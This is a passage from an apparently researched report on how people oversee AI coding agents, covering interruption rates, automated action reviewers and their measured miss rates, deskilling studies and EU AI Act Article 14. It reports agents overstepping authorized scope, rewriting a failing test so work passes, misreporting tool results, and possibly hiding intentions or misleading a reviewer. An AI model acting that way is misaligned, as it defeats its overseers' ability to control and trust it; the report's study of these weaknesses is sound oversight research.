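| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, January to September 2026 | Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 |
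|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds | About 1 minute |
| 99.9th percentile | Over 45 minutes at its peak | 55 minutes | 94 minutes |
| Turns that users interrupt | 5% for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | 4.5% | Not reported |

The populations differ too much for the table to show a trend. The developers in Baumann's study chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. Sessions in which the user gave up on the agent's work entirely may also be missing, and some of those probably ended with an interruption.

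An agent may spend much of a long turn waiting rather than working. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build-and-test process to finish. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for 30% of the time or less. But this figure counts only activity at the computer, so someone silently reading the agent's output would count as inactive.

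Interruptions are also only a small part of how people correct agents, and people seem to supervise much more between turns than during them. Baumann's team found that users pushed back in about 46% of turns, usually by correcting the agent or reporting a failure after it had finished. The exact figure is uncertain because a language model labelled the responses, and it agreed with human labels on whether there was any pushback in 79% of test cases.

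Users also pay attention to plans. In Baumann's data, 14.7% of interrupted turns stopped just as the agent finished a plan and was about to carry it out, a step that accounts for only 0.1% of tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The gap is large, though rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a small improvement. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of how developers supervise coding agents, similarly describes oversight that begins during configuration and planning. These results support check-ins at milestones more than continuous watching.

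Users can step in equally often and still end up with less secure code. Baumann's team compared ordinary sessions with "vibe coding" sessions, in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code the developer kept. Users interrupted and pushed back at similar rates in both. Yet a security scanner found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines in the vibe-coded work, against 0.15 where the person and the agent wrote the code together and 0.12 where the person wrote it all. The projects may have differed in other ways, and two kinds of warning made up almost half of the scanner's total. But the simplest explanation is that users corrected the problems they noticed but missed many of the security flaws.

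The figures on auto-approve have gone out of date fastest. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, often broad enough to allow any Python script. Even a session with permission prompts turned on could therefore run with few of them.

Then, on 14 August, Anthropic made "auto mode", in which an automated reviewer checks actions, the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. Anthropic's user guide, *Choose a permission mode*, now lists it as the built-in starting mode for recent versions. The change is a clear example of what Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, that an agent's autonomy can be a deliberate design decision. Users approved actions by default in February, but now they have to opt in to doing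 so. A high rate of auto-approval will therefore no longer be strong evidence of how far people have come to trust the agent.

### The argument against requiring approval of every action

Based on its findings, Anthropic advises policymakers that it is too early to mandate particular ways of supervising agents. It thinks a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Such a rule would force experienced users to return to approving each action, which they had mostly chosen to stop doing. Anthropic would rather policymakers focus on whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene. It asks product developers to give users a trustworthy view of what the agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

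This is a reasonable case against requiring approval for every action, but the study does not establish that watching is as safe, because it recorded how people supervised and not how many bad actions they caught or missed under each method. Experienced users may have stopped approving each action because they had found a better way to supervise or because they were bored. Boredom would be a reason to improve the approval process, but it would not show that people can do without it.

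Being able to intervene is also a limited safeguard, because people may not notice when they need to. The students in Skitka's flight simulator were well placed to intervene, but they missed many of the events that the computer aid did not announce. A policymaker who adopted Anthropic's standard would need evidence both that people notice problems and that the stop button works.

The argument is also weak against the narrower rule that Shavit and colleagues proposed, which requires approval only for high-stakes actions. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. A user could therefore approve the few actions that can't be undone and watch the rest.

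The argument may be weaker outside software. Developers can test code, compare versions and review changes before release, which makes it easier to let an agent run and correct it later. Anthropic notes that the shift away from approval may be slower, or take a different form, where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it. For example, a lawyer checking a contract drafted by an agent has no equivalent of a test suite.

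Anthropic also has a commercial reason to oppose mandatory approval, because it sells the agent and approval prompts slow its customers down. When it changed the default in August, it reported that business customers who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. This interest does not make its argument wrong, and the study lists harder tasks and default settings as other explanations for its results. But outsiders cannot check the underlying data, and Anthropic chose which figures to publish.

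In August 2026, Anthropic described a pilot of independent research access in the appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*. The pilot involved research groups at Stanford and Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Researchers with such access could examine whether the people who auto-approve are also the people who interrupt, and how often they stop a harmful action before it takes effect.

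## The case for letting an automated reviewer approve most actions

Users who don't want to approve each action or watch the agent can leave the approvals to a second model. Anthropic introduced this in Claude Code as auto mode in March 2026, and OpenAI followed in April with Auto-review for Codex, its coding agent. Supporters argue that a separate model checking every risky action protects users better than a person who approves by habit.

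### Why habitual approval may protect less

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's account of the feature, argues that frequent approval prompts make agents less secure because users find ways around the prompts. Some users switch to a mode without a sandbox. Others write very broad allow-rules, and a "sizable minority" of Codex users inside OpenAI let any command beginning with "python" run outside the sandbox. Users who keep the prompts may still approve commands they don't understand.

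Anthropic's usage data show similar behaviour. The company reported in August that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts; in March it had reported 93%. The share of active command-line users with an allow-rule for shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week. By June, 5% of users let any shell command run without approval, and another 43% did so for any script in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

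The 97% approval rate is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks. If nearly all requests are safe, a careful person will approve nearly all of them, and Auto-review itself approves about 99% of the requests it handles. Users reject 39% of plans, which shows they are willing to object. But a plan contains many choices and a command usually contains one, so some of the gap would exist even if people read both with equal care. Anthropic has more direct evidence from a trial with 1,053 paid testers, who stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

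The reviewer is a separate model because an agent is a poor judge of its own requests. Developers train the agent to complete tasks, and Trębacz and colleagues think this creates pressure to treat an approval step as one more obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run, and developers can test and improve that decision separately.

### What happens to a proposed action

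Under Auto-review, the agent still works inside a sandbox, where it can typically read files, edit the project folder and run local commands without review. Before doing anything outside those limits, such as using the network, it requests approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's user guide, Codex sends the request to a second agent instead of the user. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact action proposed, but not the first agent's private reasoning. It assesses what the user wanted and how much damage the action could do, then returns a decision with reasons.

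If the reviewer approves, the action runs. If it denies the action, Codex passes the reasons to the agent and tells it not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex also interrupts the turn after repeated denials. The user can open a list of recent denials and approve one action for a single retry, but the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

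Auto mode first applies the user's own rules, which can still block an action or require a prompt. While auto mode is on, Claude Code ignores allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code. Auto mode then lets the agent read files and edit the project folder, with a few exceptions. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about the actions it flags.

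Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic withholds the agent's visible messages and the results of tool calls from the classifier. Otherwise the agent might mislead the classifier by writing that the user had "implicitly approved" something, or a hostile web page might influence it directly. But this also removes some useful context. If the agent proposes to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

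When the automated reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually tries something safer or asks the user. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list. If blocks keep happening, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action.

Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August, and in October Anthropic announced that it would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Anthropic's user guide, auto mode is now the default in Claude Code on every plan, though an organization can turn it off.

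Neither reviewer would have caught the altered test in the shop owner's session, because both products normally allow edits inside the project folder without review. Either reviewer would have checked the unfamiliar package but might have approved it.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Auto-review. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The ratios depend on the work and on how the sandbox is set up.

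These numbers measure how rarely Auto-review interrupts people, but they would be the same whether all 713 approved actions were harmless or ten of them were disastrous. OpenAI also found that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that its own staff had approved. That is good evidence that the reviewer is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the reviewer is safe if staff approve requests without understanding them.

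OpenAI measured safety largely on synthetic cases because its real traffic contains few dangerous actions. Auto-review denied 90.3% of cases in which an overeager agent transferred data, weakened security or did something irreversible without the user intending it. It also denied 99.3% of cases in which planted instructions led the agent to run remote code, leak secrets or upload data. When OpenAI added destructive deletions and data tampering to the planted-instruction cases, the rate dropped to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

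A third test produced a catch rate of 96.1%, but it counted a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of them. In a real session, an action before the rejected one might already have done the damage.

### Anthropic's figures

In March, Anthropic tested auto mode on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed about nine of them (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorized by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not authorized it to overwrite the project's shared history.

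The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic evidently accepted more misses to make the product usable. Even a 0.4% rate produces many false alarms over a long session. If ten in 10,000 actions were dangerous, the classifier would stop about eight of them and wrongly block about 40 safe ones. This is a good reason to send blocks back to the agent before interrupting a person, since most of those interruptions would be unnecessary.

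Anthropic later compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data for training and analysis. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level tested.

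The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so it can't show how often harm occurs under each mode. Suppose the safety system flagged 1,000 of every 10,000 manually approved sessions and 3,000 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, perhaps because auto mode sessions run longer. At the reported rates, there would be 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. If the system instead flagged manually approved sessions more often, auto mode would look even better than it does in the reported rates. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates or the number of sessions.

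Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. People working on live systems may have kept manual approval because mistakes there can do serious damage, or because Anthropic advised reviewing such work personally. Either reason would put more of the serious harm in the manual group. Broad allow-rules may also have contributed to the gap, since they could let harmful actions through without a prompt in a manual session, whereas auto mode ignores them. The result is still encouraging for auto mode, but it is weaker evidence than a trial that assigned users to a mode at random.

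### When the user has not stated the limits

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the best outside test. Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code were given 128 tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, many of them deliberately vague about what the agent could touch. In one, the user asks the agent to remove old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark's answer key allows deleting only the user's own files, but an agent proposed deleting someone else's and its reviewer approved.

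Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, Qwen Code's approved 80%, and Codex's approved 93%. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because each reviewer judged its own agent's actions and the number of actions differed, with 24 from Claude Code and 84 from Codex. The reviewers also blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted actions, and were not significantly more likely to block a forbidden action than a permitted one.

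In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the results of earlier tool calls. Yang and colleagues then had the reviewers judge the recorded actions again, with and without a sentence stating the limits.

| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: limits unstated | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: limits unstated | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
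|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the limits helped a great deal, while using stronger reviewing models did not. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action. But the researchers took the limits from the answer key, so each one was stated completely and correctly. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves, and the participants in Yan's experiment found it hard to set rules for requests they couldn't foresee.

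This result supports the older case for asking the user, who knows whose files she meant. But it doesn't show that she would do better in practice. Yang's team had no human reviewers for comparison, and a tired user might approve the deletion too. The result is also consistent with the catch rates of around 90% that OpenAI reported, which came from cases designed to be dangerous. Deleting a colleague's old files looks routine unless the reviewer knows about the restriction.

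A reviewer can also make mistakes when the request is clear. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a paper on approval for coding agents, describes two commands that auto mode allowed because the user had asked for those exact commands. One ran a deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and the other ran a database update that also deleted three tables. A person would probably have approved both. The paper proposes giving the reviewer a short report of what a command changes. With this report, the reviewer blocked both commands, and the agent finished both jobs safely.

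### Objections and the companies' replies

When auto mode launched, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, objected that safeguards based on AI are inherently unpredictable. Willison prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Claude Code's reviewer was inconsistent in Yang's data, where it judged the same 24 forbidden actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

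Both companies acknowledge that their reviewers offer no guarantees. OpenAI recommends using Auto-review alongside a well-designed sandbox, and suggests adjusting the sandbox when too many routine actions need review. A sandbox largely answers Willison's objection for actions it can block outright. It doesn't help with actions a user sometimes needs, such as sending data to an outside service, because somebody has to judge each case.

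A model that deliberately hides its intentions is a harder problem. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks. They recommend more monitoring, including of the model's reasoning. A human approver has much the same weakness, because the permission prompt shows the command but not the model's motive.

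The companies also have an interest in the results of their own tests. Both have had testers attack their reviewers and have worked to fix the weaknesses the testers found. Outside firms did some of the testing for Anthropic. In August, Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. Yang's study provides some independent evidence, and its results are much less favorable, though its tasks were deliberately ambiguous.

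Anthropic argues that the remaining misses have to be compared with what users would do otherwise. It considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would skip all permission checks, and "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every action. Consistent with this, it advises users to review high-stakes production changes themselves.

The change of default only partly fits this reasoning. It moved people to auto mode if they had never chosen a mode and so had been getting permission prompts. People who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks kept that setting, although some saw a one-time offer to switch. So the users with the most to gain had to opt in, while careful users who had relied on the old default had to opt out. Anthropic can reply that the average user who gets prompts is not careful, and the trial with paid testers supports that. But a careful user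 can't tell from an average whether auto mode would be safer for her.

Users may also lose track of what the agent has done and why. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (2026), an engineer describes starting an agent at 10 p.m., which worked until 5 a.m. and left three proposed code changes for him to find in the morning. He could read the finished changes, but he hadn't seen the agent choose between approaches. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, even though Anthropic's study of agent autonomy had praised such questions as a form of oversight.

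Anthropic's own developers have shifted their attention to reviewing finished work, and are now spending less time on that too. According to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026), the team looks for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or the number of changes it has to reverse. This sensibly avoids wasted effort, but both measures count only problems that somebody notices, so a team could gradually stop understanding its own software for months before either measure got worse.

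### Whether this is human oversight

OpenAI accurately describes Auto-review as a way to run agents "without synchronous human oversight", meaning that nobody has to oversee the actions as they happen. In its snapshot, a person would have had to answer three requests out of 10,000 actions. The user still decides what the agent should do, sets the rules and can inspect the result, but a model makes the decision on nearly every risky action.

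An automated reviewer is comparable to a spam filter, which isn't human oversight of email but lets people give more attention to the messages that matter. The reviewer could do the same for an agent's user if the user redirects the saved attention to plans, unusual requests and finished work. It is unclear whether users do this. Cursor, which makes another coding agent with an automated reviewer, reports that only about 7% of chats with the reviewer enabled interrupt the user even once, but the figure doesn't measure whether users were following the other 93%.

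It therefore seems better to treat the automated reviewer as a safeguard that people need some way to oversee, since they no longer oversee each action. The list of blocked actions in Claude Code helps users find false alarms, but the misses are among the actions the reviewer approved. Codex keeps records of its reviews on the user's computer by default, so a user could check a sample of the approvals. Those actions would already have taken effect, but the user could tighten the rules for the next session.

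## The case for redesigning agents around the person who oversees them

People have to be able to recognize a bad action, whether they approve each action, watch the agent or spot-check an automated reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues argue that today's agents weaken this ability, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". They want developers to give the overseer's needs the same weight as the agent's capabilities, and they want organizations that use agents to protect their staff's attention and skills.

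### Bainbridge's irony of automation

The argument began with industrial control rooms. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, then leave those operators the jobs they couldn't automate. Those jobs are usually to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes people worse at both.

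Taking over from an automated system requires practice. Experienced operators change a process smoothly with few adjustments, but someone who has only watched for months may overshoot like a beginner, and usually has to step in when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

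Watching an automated system is no easier. According to research Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". If a computer uses more information than people can and decides faster, nobody can check each decision as it happens.

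Most work with agents gives people more time to step in than running a power plant or flying a plane does. A shop owner can stop an agent and spend an hour reading what it did, while a pilot can't pause a flight. Bainbridge thought people were impressive problem solvers when they weren't under time pressure. Having to take over in a hurry is therefore less of a worry with most agents, but people may still stop paying attention or get out of practice.

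### How the argument applies to agents

Mitchell and colleagues begin with the user's two roles and the amount of material to review, both of which are clear from how the products work. Unlike a plant operator, the shop owner supervises in addition to his main work, so every minute he spends checking delays the result he wants.

He may also have no way to find out why the agent changed course. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell's team cites a study by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anyone who relies on the tests will miss it when an agent rewrites a failing one, as the shop owner's did.

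As users approve one request after another, they pay less attention and lose track of what the agent has done. Some of the evidence for this comes from developers who use agents and report skimming requests and approving them by default, but much of it comes from older research on automation. The claim that users' skills then fade is largely an argument by analogy, because it rests mostly on studies of chatbots and medical AI.

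The most speculative part of the argument concerns training. Developers train and evaluate models partly on how users respond. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful. A model might also learn which failures users tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility, not something they have observed in a deployed agent. They support it with chatbot research in which people preferred and trusted models that agreed with them too readily. A developer could look for the loop by checking whether the work users approve is correct.

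### Evidence that skills fade

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. They recruited 52 developers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, and a random half had a chat assistant that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

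The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill that someone overseeing a coding agent needs most. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent a long time writing questions to it.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the two who asked questions may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

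The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill and did not test whether they lost existing ones. Shen and Tamkin tested only a chat assistant, but they expect a larger effect with agents, because users of agents don't even have to work out what to ask.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 participants. In the better controlled of two experiments on fractions, some participants could get answers from GPT-5 until it disappeared without warning. They then solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for people who had worked without it. In a reading test, the figures were 76% and 89%, and those who had lost the AI skipped 8% of the questions, compared with 1% for the others.

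The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the results probably reflect people's willingness to make an effort more than a loss of skill with fractions. That is still relevant to oversight, because users can easily skip checking an agent's work. But Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so the effect might wear off within hours.

Evidence over longer periods comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, before and after their clinics introduced AI that points out growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the introduction and 22.4% after. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of clinicians losing skills to AI and treats the result as an early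 signal. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients before and after differed in some respects and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 doctors before, during and after their use of such a system. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of procedures that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. But the later rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 23% to 31%, so a fall almost as large as the Polish one remains possible.

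Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Someone who supervises an agent every day is closer to the Polish doctors' situation. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

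### Making people think before they accept

Mitchell and colleagues propose cognitive forcing, among other remedies, which means making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. An agent might ask the user to write down her own view first, or to name the assumption her approval depends on.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice, and for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Before seeing them, others had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

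| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient to replace, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Rated complexity of the system, out of 5 | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but came nowhere near eliminating it. When the AI was wrong, people still did much better without the AI's help. On the complete decision, which included choosing a replacement, forcing lowered the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 30% to 26%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

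Forcing also made the system seem more complex to users, and people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The table implies that forcing lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right, since it raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong but by only one point overall. If all mistakes were equally bad, forcing would be worthwhile only with an AI that was wrong in more than about one case in five. A good agent is wrong much less often, so it makes sense to reserve forcing for actions where a wrong approval would do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal.

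A later experiment, reported in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what an agent's user does. In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which had a mistake in the plan. One group had to pick a step and say what the AI had assumed in choosing it. Another had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

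Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental load. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. But users found the question about a failed step more helpful, so a company choosing by customer feedback might pick the less effective design. The participants reviewed finished drafts rather than approving actions with real consequences, but the result suggests that one well-chosen question about a plan could be worth the interruption.

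Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped such people less on average, though these may be the users who most need help.

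### Restoring awareness and keeping skills

Mitchell and colleagues also want interfaces that help users recover their understanding of what the agent has done. Besides grouping related changes for review, developers could use another program to compare the agent's summary with the log of its actions. In the shop owner's case, the summary might begin with the fact that the agent changed a test that had failed. It could also include a sample invoice issued in late January, because he can't judge the code but knows when his customers should pay.

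The sample invoice should help because it makes checking easier. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. A longer explanation of the date function would probably not help the shop owner much. Bainbridge went further, concluding that a computer whose decisions people must monitor in detail should work at a pace and by methods they can follow, even if this is less efficient. For an agent, that could mean taking smaller steps or using a familiar tool instead of a better one.

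Other remedies are up to the organization that uses the agent:

- Training would teach people what kinds of mistakes to expect from the agent and how to notice when their own attention is slipping. Skitka's results suggest limits to this, since teaching students about both kinds of error reduced only commission errors.
- Rotation would move people between supervising and other work, with breaks and shifts for long tasks. A separate reviewer could approve actions so that nobody has to supervise an agent whose output they are waiting for.
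- Regular work without AI would keep people's own skills in use. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical.
- Planted errors, or "canaries", would test whether reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who missed one might get a break or more training.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, compares working without AI to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without autopilot. It argues that organizations should ask whether the person in charge could still do the job without the AI. That is a sensible standard for a software company that relies on its developers to review code. The shop owner would fail it because he never had the skill to write the date function. He needs results he can check without knowing how to code.

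Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organization that plants errors could avoid this by using them in practice sessions instead of live work, though people may be more careful when they know they are practising. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better.

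They recommend using several remedies together but did not test the combination. Combining remedies may not add any benefit, since two forcing questions worked no better than one in the writing experiment. Most of the organizational remedies also take staff time, which companies hope to save by using agents.

### Whether friction makes users switch the checks off

One objection is that users who find permission prompts annoying already bypass them, and harder questions would annoy them more. Mitchell and colleagues concede that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. The experiments on forcing can't show whether users would bypass harder questions, because participants had to use the design they were given.

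Suppose forcing cuts the share of wrong actions that users accept from 64% to 48%, as it did for the choice of ingredient in the meal experiment, but some users turn it off and accept every action. By a rough calculation, the overall benefit disappears if about 31% of users do this.

The objection is strong against adding a question to every prompt, but much weaker if questions are rare. In OpenAI's snapshot, the automated reviewer left the user only three questions, and spending a minute on each would be a small burden. The user could also get a question before any irreversible action, even one the reviewer would have approved.

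Employers can use breaks, rotation and separate reviewers without adding friction to the product, and they can prevent staff from turning off checks that do add friction. Individual users have no employer to do this, and a company that sells them agents may lose customers if a competitor's product interrupts less. For individual users, the most promising changes make checking easier, as the sample invoice does.

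### Whether better agents make the problem smaller

Another objection is that the problem will shrink as agents improve. Better agents make fewer mistakes, which can more than make up for less careful supervision. Suppose an agent gets one action in 100 wrong and its user catches half of the mistakes, so five get through in every 1,000 actions. A better agent gets only one in 1,000 wrong, but its user gets bored and catches only a tenth of the mistakes. Fewer than one now gets through per 1,000 actions, even though the user has become a much worse overseer.

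The World Economic Forum article therefore goes too far when it claims that capability and oversight risk "rise together". But people give better agents more to do. If the same user now delegates ten times as many actions, about nine mistakes get through instead of five. These mistakes may also be more serious if she has begun to trust the agent with her customer database.

Mitchell and colleagues reply that the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch. They cite research in which improving models' reasoning made the models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. Later training might fix that fault. They also doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts. They argue that developers can't rely on user feedback to make agents safe if users have stopped looking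 closely.

Bainbridge anticipated the objection when she wrote that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, which she called perhaps the final irony. When a system rarely needs intervention, its operators get almost no practice at intervening. That lack of practice matters most where a single missed mistake would be disastrous, such as deleting a database and its backups. When mistakes are frequent but minor and users can undo them, improving the agent may well be worth more than training its overseer further.

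## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can effectively oversee them. Most coding agents fall outside it, and it won't apply to any system before December 2027. Companies that must comply will have to decide whether it is enough to have a person approve the agent's actions, have a person watch the agent, or rely on an automated reviewer. The article also names automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe it is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias explicitly.

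### The text, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's online guide to the Act has the official wording on its page *Article 14*. The main duty, in paragraph 1, is to design high-risk systems so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Natural persons are human beings, as opposed to companies, so a second AI model can't fulfil the duty alone. Testing before release is no substitute, because the duty concerns oversight during use. The paragraph also calls for suitable "human-machine interface tools", so the duty includes the design of the screen.

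Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as the right not to suffer discrimination. Most users of coding agents worry about a wider range of harms. An agent that deletes a month of someone's work does real damage, but usually not to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

The aim of human oversight covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as proper use. The Act's definition of that term includes uses that depart from the intended purpose because of predictable human behaviour (reprinted in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). If a provider's instructions tell people to check every recommendation, accepting them all unread is arguably foreseeable misuse, since researchers have studied automation bias for three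 decades.

Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. Other things being equal, an agent that acts by itself should therefore have stronger oversight than a program that only makes suggestions. The paragraph does not specify whether stronger oversight means more approvals, better monitoring or something else. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second person read every rejected application.

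Paragraph 4 lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

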